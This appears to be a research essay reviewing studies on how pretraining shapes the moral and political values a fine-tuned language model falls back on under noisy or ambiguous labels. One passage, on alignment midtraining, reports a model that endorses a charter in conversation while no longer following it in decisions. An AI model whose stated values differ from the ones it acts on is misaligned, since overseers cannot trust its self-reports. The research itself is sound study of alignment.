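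Some of the failures may not be moral errors. To pass the test, models must reject the statement that refugees "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", which is true of some refugees. All the models failed less often when the statements described what groups should have instead of what they have. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the models have learned human aspirations against bias. But the change of wording also removes the question of whether the statement is true.

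ICM labels can also be used to train a chatbot. Alizadeh and colleagues used 4,000 of them to train an initial reward model, which labelled the rest of a set of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples. The final reward model, trained using those labels, was 71 to 75 percent accurate, close to one trained on human labels. Any moral default in the base model could reach a finished assistant this way without anyone having endorsed it.

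### Competence or convention?

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities. The models may instead have predicted the conventional answers, which the crowd raters had also given. The two explanations predict different results only where convention is mistaken or people disagree, and these datasets contain few such cases. ETHICS, for example, mostly excluded items on which its raters disagreed.

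The two readings are also partly compatible. Judging that it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat requires knowing that bad meat makes animals ill and that you have no right to experiment on someone else's dog. Applying a conventional standard to a new case therefore takes real understanding. It remains unclear why the model applies that standard rather than another.

Some of the results fit the convention reading better. In the human-rights test, ICM helped least on religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, which people argue about constantly online. If ICM drew on a moral competence independent of popular opinion, there would be no particular reason for it to help less on these subjects.

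Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They ran ICM with a prompt that named a group, such as Republicans or people in Turkey. The base model Llama-3.1-70B labelled survey questions as that group would, and its chat version then used those labels as examples for answering new questions. The chat model matched the group's most common answer 71.7 percent of the time on an international survey and 81.9 percent on an American one, compared with 71.2 and 81.0 percent when the examples used the group's real answers.

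So one base model can produce the values of many different groups, depending on which group the prompt names. This suggests that ICM recovers what a given population would say. It also means that a base model can contain unconventional values that become salient once a prompt names the people who hold them. The prompts printed in Alizadeh and colleagues' paper don't name anyone, so the model's answers depend on its default values.

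Mahbub and colleagues also replaced the ICM labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. On the international survey, performance dropped by about eight points, to its level with no examples. This closely resembles fallback, since the noise made the labels useless and the model returned to its default idea of the group. But the answers came from a chat assistant reading examples in its prompt, so the default may come partly from post-training.

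Naming the group worked poorly for some countries, probably because the pretraining data contains less text from them. Nigeria had the lowest accuracy at first. It reached 70 percent after the researchers added four human labels on the questions where the model was least certain, compared with 42 percent when the four labels were on randomly chosen questions. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose Nigeria and two other countries for their low scores.

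That approach might not help the company with the unusual rater. A base model is probably confident about quitting without notice, so a search for uncertain items would miss the ones in dispute. Confidence is also an unreliable sign that a question has a settled answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political statements about what ought to be done, and found that label-free methods were about as confident on the political statements as on the maths.

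### Were the answers in the pretraining text?

The models may also have seen the test items during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not search Llama's pretraining corpus because it is not public. They argue against this possibility indirectly, noting that the base models scored near chance on the maths and chatbot tasks when simply asked, and that the researchers had recast the original datasets as true-or-false questions. The first argument is not very strong, because a model can memorize an answer without producing it on request. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that a stray space at the end of the prompts had lowered some of those scores.

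The risk is greater for moral items. ETHICS was public for years before these models were released, and some of its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where users post their verdicts. Norm Bank includes part of ETHICS, so the two benchmarks aren't independent evidence.

Mistral-7B's 96 percent on commonsense items looks especially suspicious. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, people agreed with one another on about 88 percent of ETHICS items, as we would roughly expect if each person matched a shared consensus 94 percent of the time. On that rough estimate, a fairly small base model with no labels matched the answer key more often than a typical person would. It might have memorized some items, or it might be very good at predicting consensus.

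OLMo2's pretraining data is public, so researchers could search it for the test items. Finding none would count against memorization but not against the convention reading, which requires only that the corpus contain opinions about similar situations, and it would still contain many.

### Why did the utilitarian items go badly?

The small gains on utilitarian items could mean that the concept is less salient in base models, or that the items are harder. Alizadeh and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that the models are poor at weighing consequences across several people. The example they print requires little such weighing. It compares two accounts of an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who giggles happily in one and gets tired enough to nap without whining in the other.

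The prompt may be part of the problem, because it first frames the question as which statement is "more useful" and then as whether the first is "more pleasant". The giggling is more pleasant, but a tired babysitter might find the nap more useful. Even a model that can judge both qualities correctly could fail to identify which one the question is about.

Fine-tuning the same base models on correct labels would help separate the explanations. If accuracy rose far above the ICM result, the models must have had the ability, and low salience or the muddled prompt would explain the lower ICM score. If accuracy stayed low, the items are probably hard for models of that size. The existing human-label models don't provide this comparison because they started as chat models.

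The larger Llama got 76 percent right before ICM, despite the confusing prompt. The two small models were near chance before ICM and reached only 60 percent with it. Difficulty is therefore a plausible explanation for the small models' results, though a concept could also become more salient as models grow.

### Measuring salience

The simplest way to measure salience is to ask a model a question and see which concept it uses. In OpenAI's original weak-to-strong study, most models did poorly on seven language tasks when prompted with no examples or only five. For the largest models, though, five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning. Prompting is a crude measure, because a stray space or the word "should" can change the score even though the model is the same.

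Linear probes instead use the model's internal activations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each of six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, the researchers collect sentences on the theme and matched neutral ones. They average the model's activations over each sentence to get a list of 2,048 numbers, then train a simple classifier on these lists to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The classifier's weights define a direction in the model's activation space. Repeating this at 16 layers gives 96 directions per model.

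Such probes find moral content early in pretraining and in a range of base models. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a probe on a small OLMo-2 model detected single morally loaded words, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted", after 1,000 steps of pretraining, and its accuracy later levelled off near 97 percent. Moral meaning that depended on several words together took about 5,000 steps to become detectable, and accuracy levelled off near 77 percent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five moral themes were separable in all seven base models it examined, so post-training can't be their only source. However, the threshold for separability was fairly low, at a score above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

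These probes detect that a sentence concerns loyalty or harm, not whether the model represents the act as right or wrong. Two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to quit without notice would both recognize it as a question of loyalty.

In the OpenAI study, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original base models across a set of language tasks. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on weak labels, new probes trained on correct labels reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations. If the same happened with moral labels, it would matter whether the rater's verdicts or the conventional ones became easier to read.

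The same team also tried to raise salience directly. Before weak-to-strong training on chatbot comparisons, they fine-tuned the models to predict the text of the conversations, including the answers raters had ranked worst, but without the rankings. This added roughly 10 to 20 points to the share of the performance gap recovered, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. They caution that some of the answers may have come from stronger models, which could have leaked useful information.

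If this also works for moral concepts, the company could first fine-tune its base model on essays by people who think employees owe nothing beyond their paid hours. The rater's few dozen employment labels might then be enough, because the model would no longer assign such a low probability to the view behind them.

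## When the labels leave the question open, does the most prominent concept win?

When several features fit the training labels equally well, a fine-tuned model tends to use whichever is easiest to extract from what it learned in pretraining. The fallback thesis requires this to be true of moral concepts too. But the easiest feature may have nothing to do with morality, and a few labeled examples on which the features disagree can be enough to change which one the model uses.

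### Ease against evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) showed this pattern with grammar in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and other language models of the time to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In most training sets, a correct rule usually coincided with a shortcut. The rule might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" satisfies both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks only the rule, so the new sentence, labelled ungrammatical, is evidence against the shortcut. The researchers varied the share of such counterexamples from zero to half of the training set.

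They measured how extractable a feature was by its description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations. The description is short if a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. Across 20 pairs of rule and shortcut, models needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the rule when it was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even from data that didn't favor it over the shortcut.

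Relative extractability thus works like the prior odds in the two-concept model, and the counterexamples work like labels on disputed items. Lovering and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation, since they did not test whether making a feature easier to extract leads models to use it.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later found the same preference in reinforcement learning. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), classifiers built on small networks also relied heavily on the easier of two features when both predicted the label well, although the networks had learned both. Pretraining can change which feature a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that when a grammatical rule and a surface cue, such as whether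 "the" comes before "a", fitted the data equally well, RoBERTa models preferred the rule only after abundant pretraining.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive a preference of this kind for a very simple network, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data, and gradient descent settles on the set with the lowest total cost. For a very small weight z, the cost of using a feature is about z²/(2K), where

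K = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + g².

Here b is the feature's weight after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the network's initial weights, λ is the balance between its two layers, and g is the scale of the output weights at the start of fine-tuning. With c = 0.001, λ = 0 and g = 0, K is about 2 for a feature with a pretraining weight of 1 and 0.004 for a feature that pretraining left unused, so the penalty for using the familiar feature is about 500 times smaller. With g = 10, the two values of K are about 102 and 100, and the familiar feature's advantage nearly disappears.

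So the initial weights, like the length of training, can change how much pretraining matters. The theory assumes that the network fits every training label, and the experiments used image models and small transformers doing modular arithmetic. Neither covers noisy labels or large language models.

### A charter and a profit motive

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested motives instead of grammar. The researchers gave base models extra training on documents about a fictional shipping trade. In one set of documents, dispatchers follow a charter with seven rules about which crew to send, and in another they maximize profit. After ordinary instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which both motives lead to the same choice, then tested it on decisions where they conflict. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest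 model they tested, followed the charter 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents and maximized profit 92 percent of the time after training on the profit documents.

This is good evidence that text from before fine-tuning can determine the answer when the labels leave the question open. The trade is fictional, so ordinary web text can't explain the difference.

The effect was fragile, though. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2 percent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit model maximized profit only 46 percent of the time. This roughly agrees with the two-concept model, in which 164 consistent labels on disputed items would overcome almost any prior. Yet in conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking a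 student about its values may not reveal which ones it applies.

In another of their mixtures, which is closer to noise, 80 percent of the decisions were ambiguous, 10 percent favoured the charter and 10 percent favoured profit. In the two-concept model, equal numbers of contradictory labels cancel out and leave the prior unchanged, but in the experiment both motives weakened. This is probably because a real student has more than two options and can learn that dispatchers sometimes favour the charter and sometimes favour profit. If noisy moral labels work the same way, a student might become inconsistent on disputed items instead of falling back on its pretraining values.

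The training method mattered too. When the researchers used a different model and replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning on ambiguous ones, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percent, compared with 34 percent before. Models mostly chose profit with or without the documents. Comparing prices is simpler than applying seven rules, so simplicity may have mattered more than what the documents emphasized.

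### When a surface feature wins

When the labels leave the question open, a model can also go by a feature that isn't a value, such as writing style. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave nine chat models up to 40 choices that one user had made between pairs of AI tools. In every choice, a moral value and a superficial preference pointed the same way. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The final question swapped the styles, so that the tool that avoided harm wrote informally and the fair one wrote formally. The models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Explicit instructions to go by the value raised the figure only to 33 percent.

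The models read these choices in a prompt, without fine-tuning, and predicting from style can be reasonable when it fits someone's past choices perfectly. Still, the same thing could happen with moral labels. If most of the items on which the company's rater departs from convention mention a boss, a student might learn to accept whatever anyone does to a boss. It would then be wrong by both the rater's standard and the conventional one.

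Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each value's popularity and distinctiveness out of ten. The odds that a model followed a value fell by about 14 percent for each extra point of popularity and rose by about 25 percent for each extra point of distinctiveness. This analysis is exploratory, but it is evidence against the assumption that the most common values are the most salient.

### Asking for truth and getting politics

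With no labels at all, the evidence for prominence is stronger. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for knowledge in a model's activations without labels. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and a probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training minimizes

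(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

which favours answers that are consistent and confident. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced the method, treats its success with very few examples as a sign that truth is a salient feature.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect score by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. If p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0 whenever a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts, and many probes learned to detect which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion.

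Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more natural data, using the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Some methods only prompted the model, while others trained linear probes, including one trained with correct labels on the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

Most of these methods sorted the political statements by leaning. The statements came from LIAR, a collection from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each is labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles that combined many probes still matched the political labels better.

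The results were similar for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The only exception was a method that gives the model its own earlier predictions as examples.

Canavan and colleagues also added distractions to pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features. That is plausible, but they infer each feature's salience from its effect on accuracy,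 so salience can't also explain that effect. A separate measure of salience, such as the description length that Lovering and colleagues used, would make the claim testable.

Salience may not fully explain the results on the LIAR statements either. Checking a politician's claim often requires facts about a particular budget or vote that a fairly small model may not know, but political leaning is usually evident from the wording. The methods may have sorted the statements by politics partly because the model couldn't tell which were true.

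A model can also sort statements by politics without holding a political view. For the label-free probes, Canavan and colleagues chose which end of the scale counted as "true" by taking whichever gave the better score, so the result doesn't tell us whether the model associates truth with the left or the right. They also tested only prompts and probes, with no fine-tuning and no weak-to-strong methods.

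Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found that label-free methods were about as confident on political claims as on maths. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths. This share approaches 1 if the maths scores spread out while the political scores cluster around the middle, and equals 0.5 if both have the same distribution. It stayed below 0.6 for every method without labels for the task, even though some of these methods ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80 percent of the time.

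A low value can mean that a method is overconfident, or only that it separates maths from politics, as one probe did. But the method that reuses the model's own predictions did well on maths and was clearly overconfident on politics.

In these experiments, naming the target in the prompt usually wasn't enough. Training on a description of it may work better. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses maths examples that fit several rules, so ordinary fine-tuning can't identify the intended one. Adding a plain-language statement of the task as a training signal helped the model select the intended rule. The company could similarly have its rater write down what employees owe their employers, then use that statement in training.

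### A political lean from training on facts

The LIAR experiment used political material. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a political lean in models they had trained on almost no political material. They turned three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public pretraining data, into reward models that score true answers above false ones. They used four datasets: common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple true or false statements generated by GPT-4 and Gemini.

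The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. This lean was usually larger in larger models.

Political content in the training data could have caused this, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it with a list of keywords, read what they found, and removed the political content before training. It made up about 2 percent of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1 percent of the others.

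The researchers also checked whether quirks of wording could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations, for instance, a model could learn to penalize the word "not". They trained a simple classifier that sees only sequences of up to three words and has no pretraining. On the generated facts, its political lean was similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs. Without the generated facts, nine combinations remain, and at least eight of them lean left.

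The lean varied by topic, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty. When each topic's estimated effect is added to the overall lean, right-leaning statements scored about 0.03 higher on taxation and 0.15 higher on the death penalty, while left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 higher on labour unions. This pattern looks more like a collection of separate associations than a left-wing outlook that the model had adopted as a whole.

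One weakness of the study is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. The researchers had a small language model classify them, and it gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81 percent of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 65 percent of being conservative. If GPT-3.5 expresses left-wing positions more typically or more fluently, the reward models may have responded to the writing rather than the politics. The word-sequence classifier would probably miss a consistent difference in tone if the wording varied.

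Some of the statements also make factual claims, for example that investment in clean energy will create jobs. A model trained to recognize truth might have good reason to score these differently. But if facts explained most of the lean, climate change should have shown one of the strongest leans, and in these models its lean was close to average.

With those reservations, the study shows that a model's values can affect how it scores a topic unrelated to its labels. The labels covered science or Wikipedia entries, not labour unions, yet the trained models scored the two sides differently. This supports the second link of the thesis, that a student fills gaps in its labels with concepts it already has. The study does not test label noise, because the datasets were meant to be accurate and the researchers did not vary their error rate.

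The result also doesn't show that the models adopted the most common political position in their pretraining text. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found base models close to politically neutral overall, so training on truth may have drawn on an association between truth and certain positions rather than a political preference the models already had. The same study found that size had little effect among open chat models, so the size trend in Pythia may not hold for other models.

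Fulay and colleagues also tested three public reward models trained on human preferences, and all three leaned left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation for such results, arguing that the usual goals of alignment overlap with left-leaning principles. This explanation applies less easily to a model trained only on science questions.

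### The same labels on different base models

There appears to be no direct replication of the Pythia experiment on newer models. The closest follow-up is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about love and friendship higher.

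Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models from small chat versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed at first, then stabilized about a third of the way through training. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. That is far more than we would expect from the two-concept model, but probably few ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers bear on love versus freedom.

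A gap remained between each family and Qwen, a third family, even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still differed sharply after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

This is stronger evidence that pretraining supplies the values than the Pythia result, because the labels were the same and only the starting model differed. It fits less well with the idea that those values are simply the ones most common on the web. Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous text collections, and their values overlap. Among the ten highest-scoring words, both families had more about relationships than about achievement and freedom, but the average lead was 5 to 0 for Gemma and only 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama. A student's fallback values may therefore depend on the developer's choice of base model as well as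 on what most people write.

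## What political views do base models express?

Researchers have surveyed base models' political values more than any others. On questionnaires written for people, most base models score near the political centre, while the chat models built from them usually score further left. But the pretraining text also leans left, so researchers disagree about which stage of training produces the lean. The answer matters for the fallback thesis because it determines what political default, if any, a student has.

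### Why base models are hard to survey

A base model can continue a question without answering it. In an example from *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B is told to respond "yes" or "no" to a statement about state security but predicts some other word.

When a base model does choose an option, it may be responding to the option's position. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models tended to pick the option labelled "A", regardless of its content. The researchers cancelled this tendency by averaging each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every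 question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

This finding casts doubt on an influential earlier result. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. The four base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that models trained on the internet might "mimic similar pools of human writers". But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers are the closest to being evenly split among the answer options, so a model that answered at random would resemble them too.

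The differences between groups were also small. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for similarity to moderates and 0.768 for similarity to very liberal people, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weak evidence that base models have moderate views, and even weaker evidence about who wrote their pretraining text.

Haller and colleagues tried to get better answers by giving the models more context. They showed a model how one Swiss member of parliament answered 60 policy questions, then asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for 192 members and compared the predicted share of "yes" answers with the real one. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B both had an average error of about 9 percentage points, but they sometimes erred in opposite directions. When asked whether it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time, the base model overestimated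 agreement by 21 points and the chat version underestimated it by about 26.

A small error on this test doesn't prove that the base model had learned the politicians' views. The model predicted their individual answers correctly only 54.5 percent of the time, but always guessing the more common answer would have been correct 61.6 percent of the time. On an evenly divided question, a model that answers "yes" half the time has no average error, even if its answers are random. The base version of OLMo 7B, given the same prompts, answered "no" all 1,222 times.

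Wording also affects free-text answers. *Only a Little to the Left* collected 88,110 responses from eleven models to 89 political statements, varying both the statements and the instructions before them. The base models' near-neutral scores, mentioned earlier, were very uncertain. Base Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when prompted for its opinion on a statement, but far to the right when prompted to "please respond".

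That study also gives a score of zero to a model that agrees with both a statement and its political opposite, so a score at the centre can mean that a model has moderate positions, contradictory positions or none. A student can only fall back on a position that the base model expresses with some consistency.

### The politics of the training text

Researchers can avoid these problems by examining the training text instead of questioning the model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for six open datasets in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). In their 2026 update, they took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out sections devoted to code and maths. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting non-political documents as neutral.

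| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
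| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents were politically engaged. The share in the post-training sets was about half that, but their political text was much more one-sided.

Right-leaning documents make up 28 to 38 percent of the political text in the pretraining corpora. Suppose a student's prior odds matched the most lopsided corpus, at 2.55 to 1. In the two-concept model, a rater who errs on 40 percent of disputed items would bring those odds level after about 12 disputed labels, compared with 85 for a prior of 1000 to 1. Frequency alone would therefore create only a weak political default. Political fallback would be a serious problem only if the student favored the majority view more heavily than its pretraining text does, or if the labels carried almost no information.

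The ratios are less precise than the study's narrow confidence intervals suggest. On news articles that people had labelled, the two classifiers together found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. They also labelled 14 percent of neutral news articles as partisan. Most neutral documents in the corpora are much easier to recognize because they are about topics like Python code or cancer research. But neutral documents are so common that misclassifying 1 percent of them would account for about a sixth of the documents counted as partisan.

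Ceron and colleagues also checked which news sites the documents came from, using a list of 94 popular American outlets, 74 of them left-leaning. In the three corpora that recorded web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matching documents. The lean is in the same direction as in the classifier results, but the share would be about 79 percent even if every outlet on the list contributed equally.

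The imbalance depends heavily on the issue. Among sampled documents from the Pile that took a clear position, a large majority supported more environmental protection (1,061 to 313), but only a slim majority opposed stricter limits on migration (533 to 459).

### Do base models follow their corpora?

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in each dataset with those of the models trained on it. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with twelve sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. They sorted the statements into eight policy issues and scored each model's stance on each issue from −1 to 1.

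Across the eight issues, the stances in the data and in the base models had an average correlation of 0.84, based on four pairs of model and dataset. The average is 0.88 when three pairs with post-trained versions of OLMo 3 are included. The correlation was 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and its main corpus, and 0.88 for Falcon 2.

For Pythia, the correlation was only 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the result is compatible with no relationship. Pythia gave many invalid answers and had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues. We therefore know little about the politics of Pythia, the base model for the reward models that leaned left after training on factual statements.

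A model's stances can correlate highly with those in its corpus and still be weak. If every stance were a tenth as strong in the model as in the corpus, the correlation would still be 1. The base models' stances were rather weak, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following instructions.

The corpora are also too similar to tell from the correlations which text shaped which model. The stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, and those in RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Falcon 2 must therefore match the Pile almost as well as it matches RefinedWeb, its own corpus. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Establishing causation would require pretraining the same model on corpora with different political mixtures.

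### Base and chat models on a scale of American voters

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, provide the main evidence that the lean comes from post-training. In a 2026 revision, they compared three base models with their chat versions using policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. They used the voters' answers to build a single left-right scale, on which strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2 in 2022. Each model answered every question ten times, five times with the options reversed, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer.

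All three chat versions scored well to the left of their base models:

| Model family | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions was nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The base models were mostly within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. The exception was Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. The chat versions scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions, where strong Democrats averaged −2.53.

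The researchers dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version supported every proposal when "Support" was the first option and opposed every proposal when "Oppose" came first. The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85 percent of the time, so the order of the options can't explain most of their answers.

But reversing the options wouldn't reveal whether a model tends to support whatever proposal it reads. Such a model would score near the centre because it would endorse both liberal and conservative proposals, and a model that always said "no" would score there too. The three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which could reflect real positions on each issue or a general tendency to agree.

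The main prompt in the study also told models to pretend to be a US voter. A base model that followed this instruction and predicted what a typical voter would say would score near the centre even if its pretraining text leaned left.

Other studies have also found leftward shifts. *Only a Little to the Left* found that the chat versions were further left than the base models in all three open model families it tested. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. But a model that AI21 Labs had tuned on human feedback still resembled the base models, so post-training doesn't always move a model left.

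How far left a chat model appears also depends on the test. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences, many of them political. The chat version responded to every political one with balanced text. Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from making models either agree or disagree. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that chat models agreed most with left-wing parties on an abstract Swiss questionnaire, but with centrist parties on actual referendum proposals.

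The format of the questions can't be the whole explanation, though. Aldahoul and colleagues also asked five chat models political questions from real conversations and had other language models judge the replies. The judges, which agreed with one another only moderately, rated 64 to 80 percent of each model's replies neutral. For every model, they rated more replies liberal than conservative, and the gap was 7 to 24 percent of all the model's replies.

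### How far do the findings conflict?

Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is already present after pretraining, while Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions seem to.

The studies have no base model in common, and the first used European policy statements while the second used American ones. They also define the centre differently. In the first study, a stance of zero means a model agrees and disagrees equally often, while in the second, the centre depends on how Americans answer. Suppose 65 percent of voters support a climate measure. A model that supports it has a left-leaning stance by the first definition, but by the second it gives the same answer as most voters.

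Post-training could also turn a base model's weak lean into a strong one, because it can make a model's answers much more definite. Santurkar and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's feedback-trained models typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. If a base model gives the left-leaning answer 55 percent of the time, a similar change would make it give that answer nearly every time, even if post-training contained no politics.

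Sharpening alone can't explain the shifts on the voter scale, however. It leaves the most probable answer to each question unchanged, and the researchers had already scored the base models by their most frequent answers, which were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative. To bring the chat versions close to strong Democrats, post-training must have changed the most probable answer to many questions, at least for Qwen and Falcon, which started nearest the centre.

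The one-sided political text in OLMo 3's post-training data suggests how this could happen, although Qwen's and Falcon's developers may have used very different data. Another possibility is that post-training selects one of the many voices a base model learned to imitate in pretraining, and makes that voice's political views the default. In Tam's experiment, the base model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". When developers train a model to write as one consistent assistant, they may also select the politics of the people who usually write that way.

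The evidence best fits a weak political lean in base models that varies by issue, and a much stronger lean after post-training. Running both tests on the same base models would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the questions and how much from the choice of models.

### What would a student fall back on?

If base models are near the centre, a student that starts from one has little partisan default to fall back on. Poor labels on political questions might make it inconsistent, but they shouldn't make it consistently lean left. If the correlations with the corpora are causal, the default would exist mainly on issues where the text favours one side, such as the environment. There would be almost none on law and order, where stances were weak in both the pretraining text and most of the models.

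A base model can score near the centre of a political scale and still have firm answers to individual questions. It might strongly favour a conservative answer on policing and a liberal one on health care, which would cancel out in its overall score. A student built from it could then keep both answers despite noisy labels. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the base model's odds on each disputed question.

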